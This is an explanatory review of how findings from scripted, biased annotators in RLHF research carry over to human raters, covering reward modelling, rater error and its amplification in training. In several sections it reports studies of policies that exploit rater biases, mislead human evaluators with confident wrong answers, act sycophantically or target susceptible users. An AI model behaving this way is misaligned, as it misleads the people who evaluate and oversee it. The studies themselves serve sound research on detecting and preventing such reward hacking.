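# How far results from scripted, biased annotators carry over to human raters

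## What is a scripted annotator, and why use one in place of people?

A scripted annotator is a program that replaces a human rater during an AI system's training. It receives one of the system's outputs, or two side by side, and returns a verdict using a fixed rule written by a researcher. Because the researcher wrote the rule, they also know which verdicts are wrong. Nobody knows this about human raters' verdicts, which is the main reason researchers use scripted annotators.

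Wrong verdicts matter because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human judgments of their answers. Training makes a model produce more of whatever is judged well. If raters favor long answers, a model can do well by writing at length, whether or not the extra length helps anyone. To study this under controlled conditions, researchers build a rater with a fault they choose, train a model on its verdicts, and check whether the model learns to exploit the fault. Models quite often do, but it is much less clear what that implies about models trained on people's verdicts, and the answer depends on how the training works.

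### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers call this system the policy. The score is easy to supply in chess, but nobody has a formula for the helpfulness of a reply. Most people who see two replies can still say which they prefer, and RLHF derives the score from those choices.

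Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with deep neural networks, on Atari video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds. Meanwhile, a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict the contractors' picks, and the policy trained on its predictions. The reward model makes the method practical because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and a person doesn't have to judge all of it. These experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

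For language models, RLHF usually runs in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. RLHF now shares the later phases of training with other methods, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to measure.

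Turning picks into scores requires some assumption about how picks come about. Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, *r*, and makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

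The expression on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives 0.73 for this difference of 1, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. The figure rises to 95 in 100 when the difference is 3, and it is 50 when the scores are equal. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game in much the same way.

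Fitting the reward model reverses this process, estimating the scores from the picks. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the rater's pick, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program then adjusts the scores slightly to lower the average penalty.

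The formula allows for indecision by predicting that raters will be split when two answers have similar values of *r* and nearly unanimous when the values are far apart. It has no term for bias. If raters reliably prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the fit can only account for this by giving longer answers a higher *r*, as it would if they were better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. This accounts for random error, which is unrelated to the features of the output. Systematic error depends on those features and favors the same kinds of answers each time, so the reward model learns it as if it were a real preference.

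### True, human and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The true reward is what the designers want, for instance that a program be correct. Researchers can establish it with thorough tests or with experts who have no time limit, but this is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is what actual raters would approve when working under time pressure and taking the usual shortcuts. The training reward is the signal the policy receives, which in RLHF is the reward model's score.

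A policy exploits an evaluator when it gains reward through the evaluator's errors, without doing the task better. If further training raises the training reward while true quality falls, this is usually called overoptimization.

People can catch a reward model's error more easily when they don't share it. Wen and colleagues cite an early summarization system that trained on ROUGE, an automatic score, and learned to write high-scoring summaries that were barely readable. Anyone who looked at one could reject it. Suppose instead that raters are swayed by confident rhetoric, and that the reward model has learned the same weakness from their choices. A policy that learns to argue confidently for wrong answers then gets both a high training reward and human approval, so people reviewing its answers would not notice the problem.

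### Kinds of artificial annotator

The simplest artificial annotator is an oracle that makes no errors. Christiano and colleagues compared their human contractors with one. Given two clips, the program looked up the score each had earned in the game and picked the higher-scoring clip, so human reward and true reward were the same by construction.

An oracle can also have adjustable flaws. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, starts from the same oracle and adds settings for several human failings, such as picking the wrong clip by accident or giving too much weight to the end of a clip.

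A planted bias is more pointed, because the experimenter rewards one particular irrelevant feature on purpose. A current example comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They take the score that a language model gives to an answer and add a bonus:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{clean score} + \alpha \cdot b$$

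Here *b* is 1 if the answer contains the chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. The features in their experiments were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing and open self-praise. In their main experiments α was 0.5, so a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.4 receives 0.9 if it contains self-praise, more than a good answer that scores 0.8 without any.

Some rules imitate a habit that researchers have observed in people. Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human judgments of computer programs, so they first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. So for training, Wen and colleagues used a rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

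With a language-model annotator, the researcher writes a prompt instead of a rule, asking the model to score or compare outputs as a person might. In *DxHF* (2025), a study of interfaces for collecting feedback, the model rates the helpfulness of two texts between 0 and 1. A Bradley–Terry-style formula then turns the two ratings into a choice, with a parameter that sets how consistently the better-rated text wins. A simulated user also takes one side of a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play people who ask a chatbot for advice or for help with a booking, then give its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

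Strictly speaking, prompted models and simulated users are not scripted annotators, because their errors come from training and nobody specified them. The distinction is less clear in practice. The clean score used by Wang and colleagues also comes from a language model, and they say that "unbiased" means only that no bonus has been added. They know exactly what bias they added, but not what biases the score already had.

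### What the substitution buys, and what it assumes

The main attraction of an oracle is that an experimenter can measure the result of training against the same score that generated the feedback. Human feedback provides no such exact standard because, as Lee and colleagues point out, no one has access to the reward function inside a human rater's head.

Scripted annotators are also cheaper than people. Lambert, in the 2026 edition of the book, puts the cost of a single preference judgment at a dollar or more for a human, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent for a language model. A few lines of code that read off a game score cost almost nothing to run and return judgments immediately, so a researcher can repeat a training run ten times with different random seeds, which few budgets would cover with human raters.

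For studying exploitation, the main benefit of a planted bias is that the experimenter can turn it off. Wang and colleagues plant one because an ordinary rater, human or artificial, has many biases at once. When a policy trained on such a rater goes wrong, it is hard to tell which bias was responsible, when the problem began, or whether a rising score reflects better answers. With a planted bias, the experimenter can subtract the clean score from the total at every training step to track how much the bias adds. A second run without the bias shows what would have happened otherwise. Lee and colleagues likewise change one setting of their oracle at a time to isolate its effect, though they grant that any single flaw may not model a real person exactly.

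These advantages help explain why human raters have become somewhat scarce in the literature. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their method on anyone other than their own authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts.

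Using a scripted annotator requires assumptions about people, which the experiments rarely state. Using an oracle with flaws assumes that a person's choices reflect one stable score and that errors are departures from it. Planting a bias assumes that a rater's weakness is a separate addition to their judgment, has the same size for every answer that shows the feature, and stays constant while the policy changes. Using a single script assumes that raters are much alike.

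Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and artificial preference data is the reverse. If that is right, a program with one strong, consistent fault resembles a language-model judge more than it resembles a crowd of people. But human data is low-bias only relative to artificial data, because people also make systematic errors. Wen and colleagues collect evidence that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, flattering or long.

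### Three questions of external validity

In social science, external validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds for other people, tasks and systems. According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), even a perfectly randomized experiment cannot guarantee it. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide it into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Work with scripted annotators tends to generalize across all four at once, from programs to people and from a small model on a narrow task to a commercial one in general use. Here it is more practical to ask whether the scripted annotator errs as people do, whether training on its feedback produces the same policy as training on human feedback, and whether the resulting policy fools real people.

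Scripted annotators can err differently from people and still lead to similar training results, as a small study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) illustrates. Eight participants rated clips of simulated robots, and their ratings were compared with simulated ones computed directly from the score each clip had earned. Some participants sorted the clips into four grades and others into as many as twelve, and they often gave different grades to clips with similar scores. Yet policies trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on the simulated ones. This evidence is limited because the study had only eight participants and its training method uses only the order of the grades. It also did not test raters with a deliberately planted fault that the policy could exploit.

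The opposite mismatch is more worrying. An artificial rater might agree with people on nearly every ordinary output and still train a different policy, because training moves the policy towards outputs that score unusually well. Agreement on those outputs may be poor even if average agreement is high, so we can't infer much about exploitation from a high rate of agreement on a fixed sample.

A trick that works on a scripted annotator may look absurd to a person. Wen and colleagues note that misleading people is harder than exploiting the training reward, because the policy receives the training reward directly and never receives the human reward. The only way to find out whether a trained policy fools people is to show its outputs to people who do not know which policy wrote them, and compare their verdicts with the truth.

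How closely simulated users must match real ones depends on the claim. Williams and colleagues concede that theirs do not represent real users in every setting, but argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to respond in the same way, because a policy can learn to single them out. This is a much weaker requirement than resembling the average rater. But it is still a claim about people, and no number of simulated conversations can establish that the minority exists.

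## Which kinds of rater error can a trained model exploit?

A policy can exploit rater errors only if they favor some answers over others, however often they occur. With enough data, a reward model can average out random misclicks even if raters make them one time in five. But it can learn a bias from raters who are wrong only one time in twenty if their errors always concern the same kind of answer, and the policy can then exploit that bias. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this distinction exact, and a small invented example shows most of its consequences.

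Suppose a user asks a factual question, and the policy can give either a confident wrong answer or a hedged right one. If a share *p* of the raters' verdicts go to the wrong answer, a reward model with plenty of data learns this gap between the two scores:

$$r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{right}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the gap between the two scores. When the gap is positive, training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. If confidence sways every rater equally, so that each picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

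### Random flips

Now let each verdict flip by chance at a rate *e*. The wrong answer wins when a rater prefers it and the verdict stands, or when a rater prefers the right answer and the verdict flips:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *p′* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½). Flips move the preference towards an even split but don't reverse it as long as *e* is below one half. With 25% flips, the 60% in the example becomes 55% and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The model still gains reward by misleading the raters, but only about half as much. Likewise, if the raters had favored the right answer 60% of the time, it would still lead by 0.20 after the flips.

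Random error increases the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference. At the usual 5% significance level, telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about 100 comparisons, and telling a 55% preference from one takes about 400. If random error reverses each choice with probability *e*, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 4 when *e* is 0.25 and 25 when it is 0.4.

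*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench accuracy for reward models trained on partly random labels. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random. A random label is still right about half the time, so randomizing three quarters of the labels flips only about 37.5% of them. The noise did the most harm in reasoning and in difficult chat comparisons, where the true gaps between answers are probably small. A consistent shift in how annotators used the rating scale barely changed accuracy, so even a consistent error can be harmless if it affects all answers equally.

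Research on reward models also usually uses random flips to simulate human error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests robustness to noise by swapping the winner and the loser in a fixed share of comparisons, chosen at random. The swaps are meant to represent human annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a training method that builds in the same assumption, giving each comparison weight 1 − ε as labelled and weight ε with the label reversed, where ε is below 0.5. Passing such a test shows that a method copes with errors that favor no answer, but it is no evidence about errors that a policy could exploit.

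### Errors that depend on the answer

The flip formula assumes the same flip rate for every pair of answers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead let the chance of a wrong label depend on the prompt and the response. They used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, three datasets whose labels came from people. The figures are rough because the software cannot distinguish a rater's mistake from an unusual taste, but they suggest that no single error rate describes all human feedback.

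An overall error rate doesn't show whether a model can exploit the errors. If raters get 10% of comparisons wrong at random, they still prefer the better response on average, by a slightly smaller margin. Suppose instead that they are wrong on every comparison involving a long calculation, because they can't check it, and right on all the others. If those comparisons make up 10% of the total, an audit would measure 90% accuracy in both cases. But in the second case the reward model learns to prefer bad calculations, and training then pushes the policy to produce more of them.

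A trained model can exploit even random rater errors if they are more frequent for some answers than for others. Suppose raters prefer answer A to a standard reply 80% of the time and answer B to the same reply 70% of the time. A is tiring to read, so 30% of the verdicts on it flip by chance, while none of the verdicts on B do. A's rate drops to 62%, and B now looks better. A policy trained on these comparisons would drift towards answers that are easy to judge, although no rater is biased in their favor.

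Whether errors cancel across raters is a further question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through it for a possible source of error that researchers rarely record, the rater's condition at the time. They write the preference that reaches the reward model as an average over rater states *s*, such as being rested or being distressed after hours of reading harmful content:

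$$\bar{p}(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,p_s(y \succ y')\,\right]$$

If the states shift verdicts independently and around a stable center, they add random noise that matters less as the dataset grows. If some states are common and shift verdicts in the same direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when raters work independently. Where shared conditions also make raters' errors correlated, each extra rater adds less information, and checks that rely on agreement between raters can miss the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not measured the effect.

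Scripted annotators can differ from each other without sharing any such bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on feedback from 100 scripted annotators per task. Four random settings defined each annotator: how noisy its choices were, how short-sighted it was, how often its verdicts flipped (between 0% and 20%) and how readily it called a tie. Existing training methods handled this variety poorly enough that Xue and colleagues designed a new one. But every annotator computed its verdicts from the true reward, and the only systematic error was short-sightedness, which gave extra weight to the end of a clip. No annotator could be fooled by a robot that only looked as if it were walking, so the experiment tests how well a method handles disagreement but provides little evidence about deception.

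### Pooling unlike raters

In the example so far, every rater was equally susceptible to confidence. Suppose instead that 30% of raters choose the confident wrong answer 95% of the time, and the other 70% choose it 45% of the time. The pooled figure is still 60% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45), so the learned gap is still 0.41, and the reward model cannot distinguish this population from the uniform one. Training still favors the wrong answer even though 70% of raters lean slightly towards the right one, because the other 30% choose the wrong answer almost every time.

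Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the general theory. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, which covers differences between raters, passing moods and lapses of reason. Their main theorem states that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks answers by their Borda count. In this setting, the Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the pool:

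$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of answers under comparison, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the pooled probability of choosing *a* over *b*. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the pool, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also implies that uniform random flips don't change the ranking when there are more than two answers, because each probability becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p* and each Borda count changes by the same formula.

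*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a later review, points out that Borda count, an old voting rule, can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. In the factual question, suppose the right answer beats both the confident wrong answer and a third, rambling answer in 55% of comparisons, while the wrong answer beats the rambling one in 95%. Against the other two answers, the right answer wins 55% of the time on average and the wrong answer wins 70%, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer first. What the reward model learns about two answers can therefore depend on which others were in the pool. The review also cautions against taking the voting analogy too far, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of related outputs and changes while developers collect the data.

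A second consequence is that comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training removes the information, even though the majority gains little and the rest lose a lot. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. The answers can still be ranked correctly by average benefit if the disturbance from hidden context has the same distribution for every answer and some mild technical requirements are met. Random flips at a uniform rate are harmless for much the same reason, but a bias toward confident answers breaks the condition.

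Pooling raters' comparisons can create a weakness that no individual rater has. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters were asked to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. All the raters may have followed their instructions, but the combined model had no information about which instructions each rater was given, and a policy could have exploited that. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead had a reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by the low end of the range, the figure fell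 from 25% to 13%. These were 2023 reward models, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the theorem does not depend on the model.

Even when the right answer wins the pooled vote, a policy can still exploit a minority of raters if it can recognise them. Suppose 10% of raters choose the confident wrong answer 95% of the time, and the other 90% choose it 20% of the time. Pooled across raters, the wrong answer wins 27.5% of comparisons, so the right answer leads by 0.97 in log-odds. A policy that gives everyone the same answer does best with the right one, which wins 72.5% of comparisons. A policy that can recognise the susceptible 10% can give them the wrong answer and everyone else the right one, which wins 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 81.5%.

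This strategy works only if the reward also depends on who is judging. It does when users' own ratings supply the reward, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, or when the reward model can detect the same cues in the conversation as the policy can. A reward model that can't detect them gives the wrong answer the same low score for every user.

### When training amplifies an error

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training turns a bias in raters' verdicts into a bias in the model's behaviour. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their analysis applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, including confident error.

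RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving far from the model it started as. The ideal result of such training multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by *e*^(β × gap). The table applies this to the invented raters, assuming a β of 5 and a policy that initially gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

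| Raters | Pooled choice of the wrong answer | Learned gap | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 65% |
| The same, with 25% random flips | 55% | 0.20 | 41% |
| 30% choose it 95% of the time, 70% choose it 45% | 60% | 0.41 | 65% |
| 10% choose it 95% of the time, 90% choose it 20% | 27.5% | −0.97 | 0.2% |

Random flips slow the shift towards wrong answers, but doubling β to 10 brings the second row back to 65%. Noisy raters therefore give no lasting protection against a bias they also share.

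With many possible answers, Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the share of answers with the behaviour by

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where *q* is the share before training, *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, *m*₀ is the average over those that do not, and *Z* is the average over all of them. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ exceeds *m*₀. If the starting model never shows the behaviour, or always does, *q*(1 − *q*) is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

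When training is weak, the condition simplifies to whether answers that show the behaviour have a higher average reward than answers that do not. If the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes the raters' choices, this can be calculated from their preferences. Weak training amplifies the behaviour if the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averaged over every pairing of an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not, are positive, where *p* is the probability that raters prefer the answer that shows it.

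Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can choose the bad answers in nearly all comparisons while the reward model still scores those answers lower on average. This can happen because the scores are log-odds, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If nine in ten of the policy's wrong answers are plausible and beat the right answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and beats it 1% of the time, wrong answers win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average score is still 0.09 below that of the right answer, so very gentle training makes them rarer.

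That reassurance holds only until β passes about 0.1. By then the policy has begun to drop the absurd answers, and the plausible wrong ones pull the total back up. Random error can also do real damage here. When 25% of raters' choices are flipped, the average log-odds rises from −0.09 to +0.07, because flips shrink large losses far more than narrow wins. Flips never reverse a comparison in expectation, but they can hide how strongly raters reject the worst answers.

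People may stop rewarding confidence once it becomes ridiculous, so how their bias varies from one wrong answer to another matters as much as its average size. A constant planted bonus, like the one Wang and colleagues use, omits this variation because even an absurd answer receives the full bonus.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the condition in real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy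 on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

The agreeing and correcting responses in the test were produced with separate instructions, so part of the difference may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The test also used only small reward models, with at most about seven billion parameters. Still, the result links the direction of a policy's drift to a measurable property of rewards learned from people. That property varies by prompt, since the rewards favored correction on most prompts but not all.

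### A slightly wrong model of the rater

Developers never know the exact form of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct account of it is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, where a program infers what a person wants from their actions. Pairwise comparisons pose a similar difficulty, because both methods rely on an assumed formula for how people choose.

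Hong and colleagues first prove that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any margin, however small, there is a possible human whose behaviour lies within that margin of the assumed formula but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof changes the person's behaviour at the actions in the dataset and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second result excludes them by requiring that the probability of each action respond smoothly to the reward (formally, that it be strongly log-concave). The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the model of the human.

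The second result agreed with simulations of demonstrators who were short-sighted or who misunderstood how their surroundings worked. It also agreed with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved closer to their actual behaviour.

This is good news for reward inference, but it covers only part of the problem. Hong and colleagues measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one. They did not measure how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform, because some environments amplify small differences between the two rewards, and no general bound on performance exists. Exploitation happens during policy training, when optimizing for high reward leads the policy to the few places where the reward model is wrong.

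*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a program could often infer the reward well if it knew the type of irrationality, and that irrational behaviour was sometimes even more informative than rational behaviour. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. By the same logic, a designer could subtract a known bias from the reward. With human raters, the designer would first have to measure the bias and show that it stays the same across different kinds of answers.

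### Evidence from mislabelled images

Image classification offers the most direct comparison of human errors with artificial ones, because the pictures have accepted correct labels. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers, three per image, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking a majority vote cut this to 9%.

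The errors clustered on particular images. Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures within each class into groups that looked alike and found that the pattern of mistakes differed between groups far more than chance would explain (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). Their totals imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label to about 240 images. If the workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, we would expect about three such images. In CIFAR-100, a companion set with a hundred classes, the most common label for pictures of streetcars, shrews and pine trees was wrong. More workers of the same kind would only have confirmed these mistakes. Some "errors" were reasonable, though. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, workers often labeled it "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

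Wei and colleagues then built artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but with errors that didn't depend on the individual picture. A network trained in the standard way did 4 to 9 percentage points better on CIFAR-10 with the artificial errors than with the human ones. On CIFAR-100 the difference was about 1 point, and some training methods designed for noisy labels removed it almost entirely.

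An earlier paper, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), seems to contradict this, since it found that realistic errors did less harm than artificial ones. Across ten noise levels from 0% to 80%, a standard network trained from scratch to recognise car models averaged 78% accuracy with realistic errors and 54% with random ones. But the realistic errors were wrong pictures returned by image searches, and people only checked which results were wrong. The artificial errors were also cruder than those of Wei and colleagues, since any wrong class was equally likely. A wrong search result for a car often shows something similar, which may be why it does less harm than a random label.

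The two studies agree that a remedy that works on artificial errors may do much less for realistic ones. When half the labels were wrong, Jiang and colleagues' method improved accuracy on a set of everyday images by 16.3% if the errors were random and by 2.4% if they came from the web.

For RLHF, the analogy supports only the claim that people's errors depend on what they are looking at and that different people often make the same ones. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, so learning to mislabel streetcars doesn't cause it to see more of them. But a policy chooses its own outputs, and if raters overrate one kind of answer, training leads it to produce more of that kind.

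## How do the errors of human raters differ from scripted ones?

A scripted annotator shown the same two answers twice gives the same verdict, apart from any noise the researcher has added. People often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time.

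Instability alone doesn't distinguish human raters from scripted ones. Suppose each person has a fixed preference for every pair, and each verdict flips with probability *e*. Ignoring ties, a person's verdicts in the two sessions agree if neither or both flip, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². This equals 0.68 when *e* is 0.2, the highest flip rate that Xue and colleagues gave their scripted annotators. The participants were also less reliable when they had called a reply only slightly better, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for answers with similar scores.

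Studies have also found patterns in human raters' errors that a policy could learn. These patterns depend on who is judging and how the task presents the answers. There is less evidence on how a single rater's errors change over time.

### Variation between people

Raters who contradict themselves may also lean in a particular direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for near-duplicates that the same person had scored twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same offer of help three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also report that the median rater's inconsistency rate was 56%, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless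 a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow an explanation from survey research, the non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random from one occasion to the next, apparently because they had no opinion on it. Of 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that the rater made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers judged whether the content could support a real preference, so the proportions depend partly on interpretation.

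In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, removing those raters would make the averages steadier without pushing them in one direction. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. But a simulation that sets each rater's noise and bias independently of each other would leave out this link. Developers could not easily screen for inconsistent raters either,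 because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

Human raters disagree even when they are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, they scored eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of potential harm, from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores lay about 0.60 points from their average, than about replies on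 attention deficit disorder, where the figure was 0.46.

The lowest correlation was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states what a chatbot cannot do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for this. When a colleague gave a reply a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, whereas the colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

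Some of this disagreement would disappear in pairwise comparisons, where uniform strictness has no effect. But the strict psychiatrist's criterion is almost a script. A policy could meet it by adding one sentence to every reply, even if the rest of the reply ignored limits.

How much the psychiatrists disagreed also depended on which model had written the reply. In ratings of boundaries, the average deviation was 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest that Jafari and colleagues single out. Three psychiatrists cannot represent their profession, but the finding suggests that a reliability figure measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's, or for the same policy's answers later in training.

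For human raters, how hard an item is to judge seems to depend partly on how researchers ask the question. A script that makes more mistakes on close pairs instead treats certain pairs as hard for everyone. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. Two students judged each pair in two ways, by choosing between the replies and by scoring each reply separately. In each format, the two students disagreed widely on about one item in ten, but the overlap between these two sets of items was only 25%. With only two students per item, chance would reduce the overlap even if difficulty were a fixed property of the item.

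### Dependence on context

In the same experiment, students' verdicts often differed between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's direct choices between replies with the preferences implied by that student's own scores, and the two matched 60% of the time. Two students choosing directly between the same replies agreed 59% of the time. After correcting for chance, students agreed with themselves somewhat better than with each other (0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). They used the two formats at different times, so some of the mismatch is probably the ordinary instability seen in the three-day retest.

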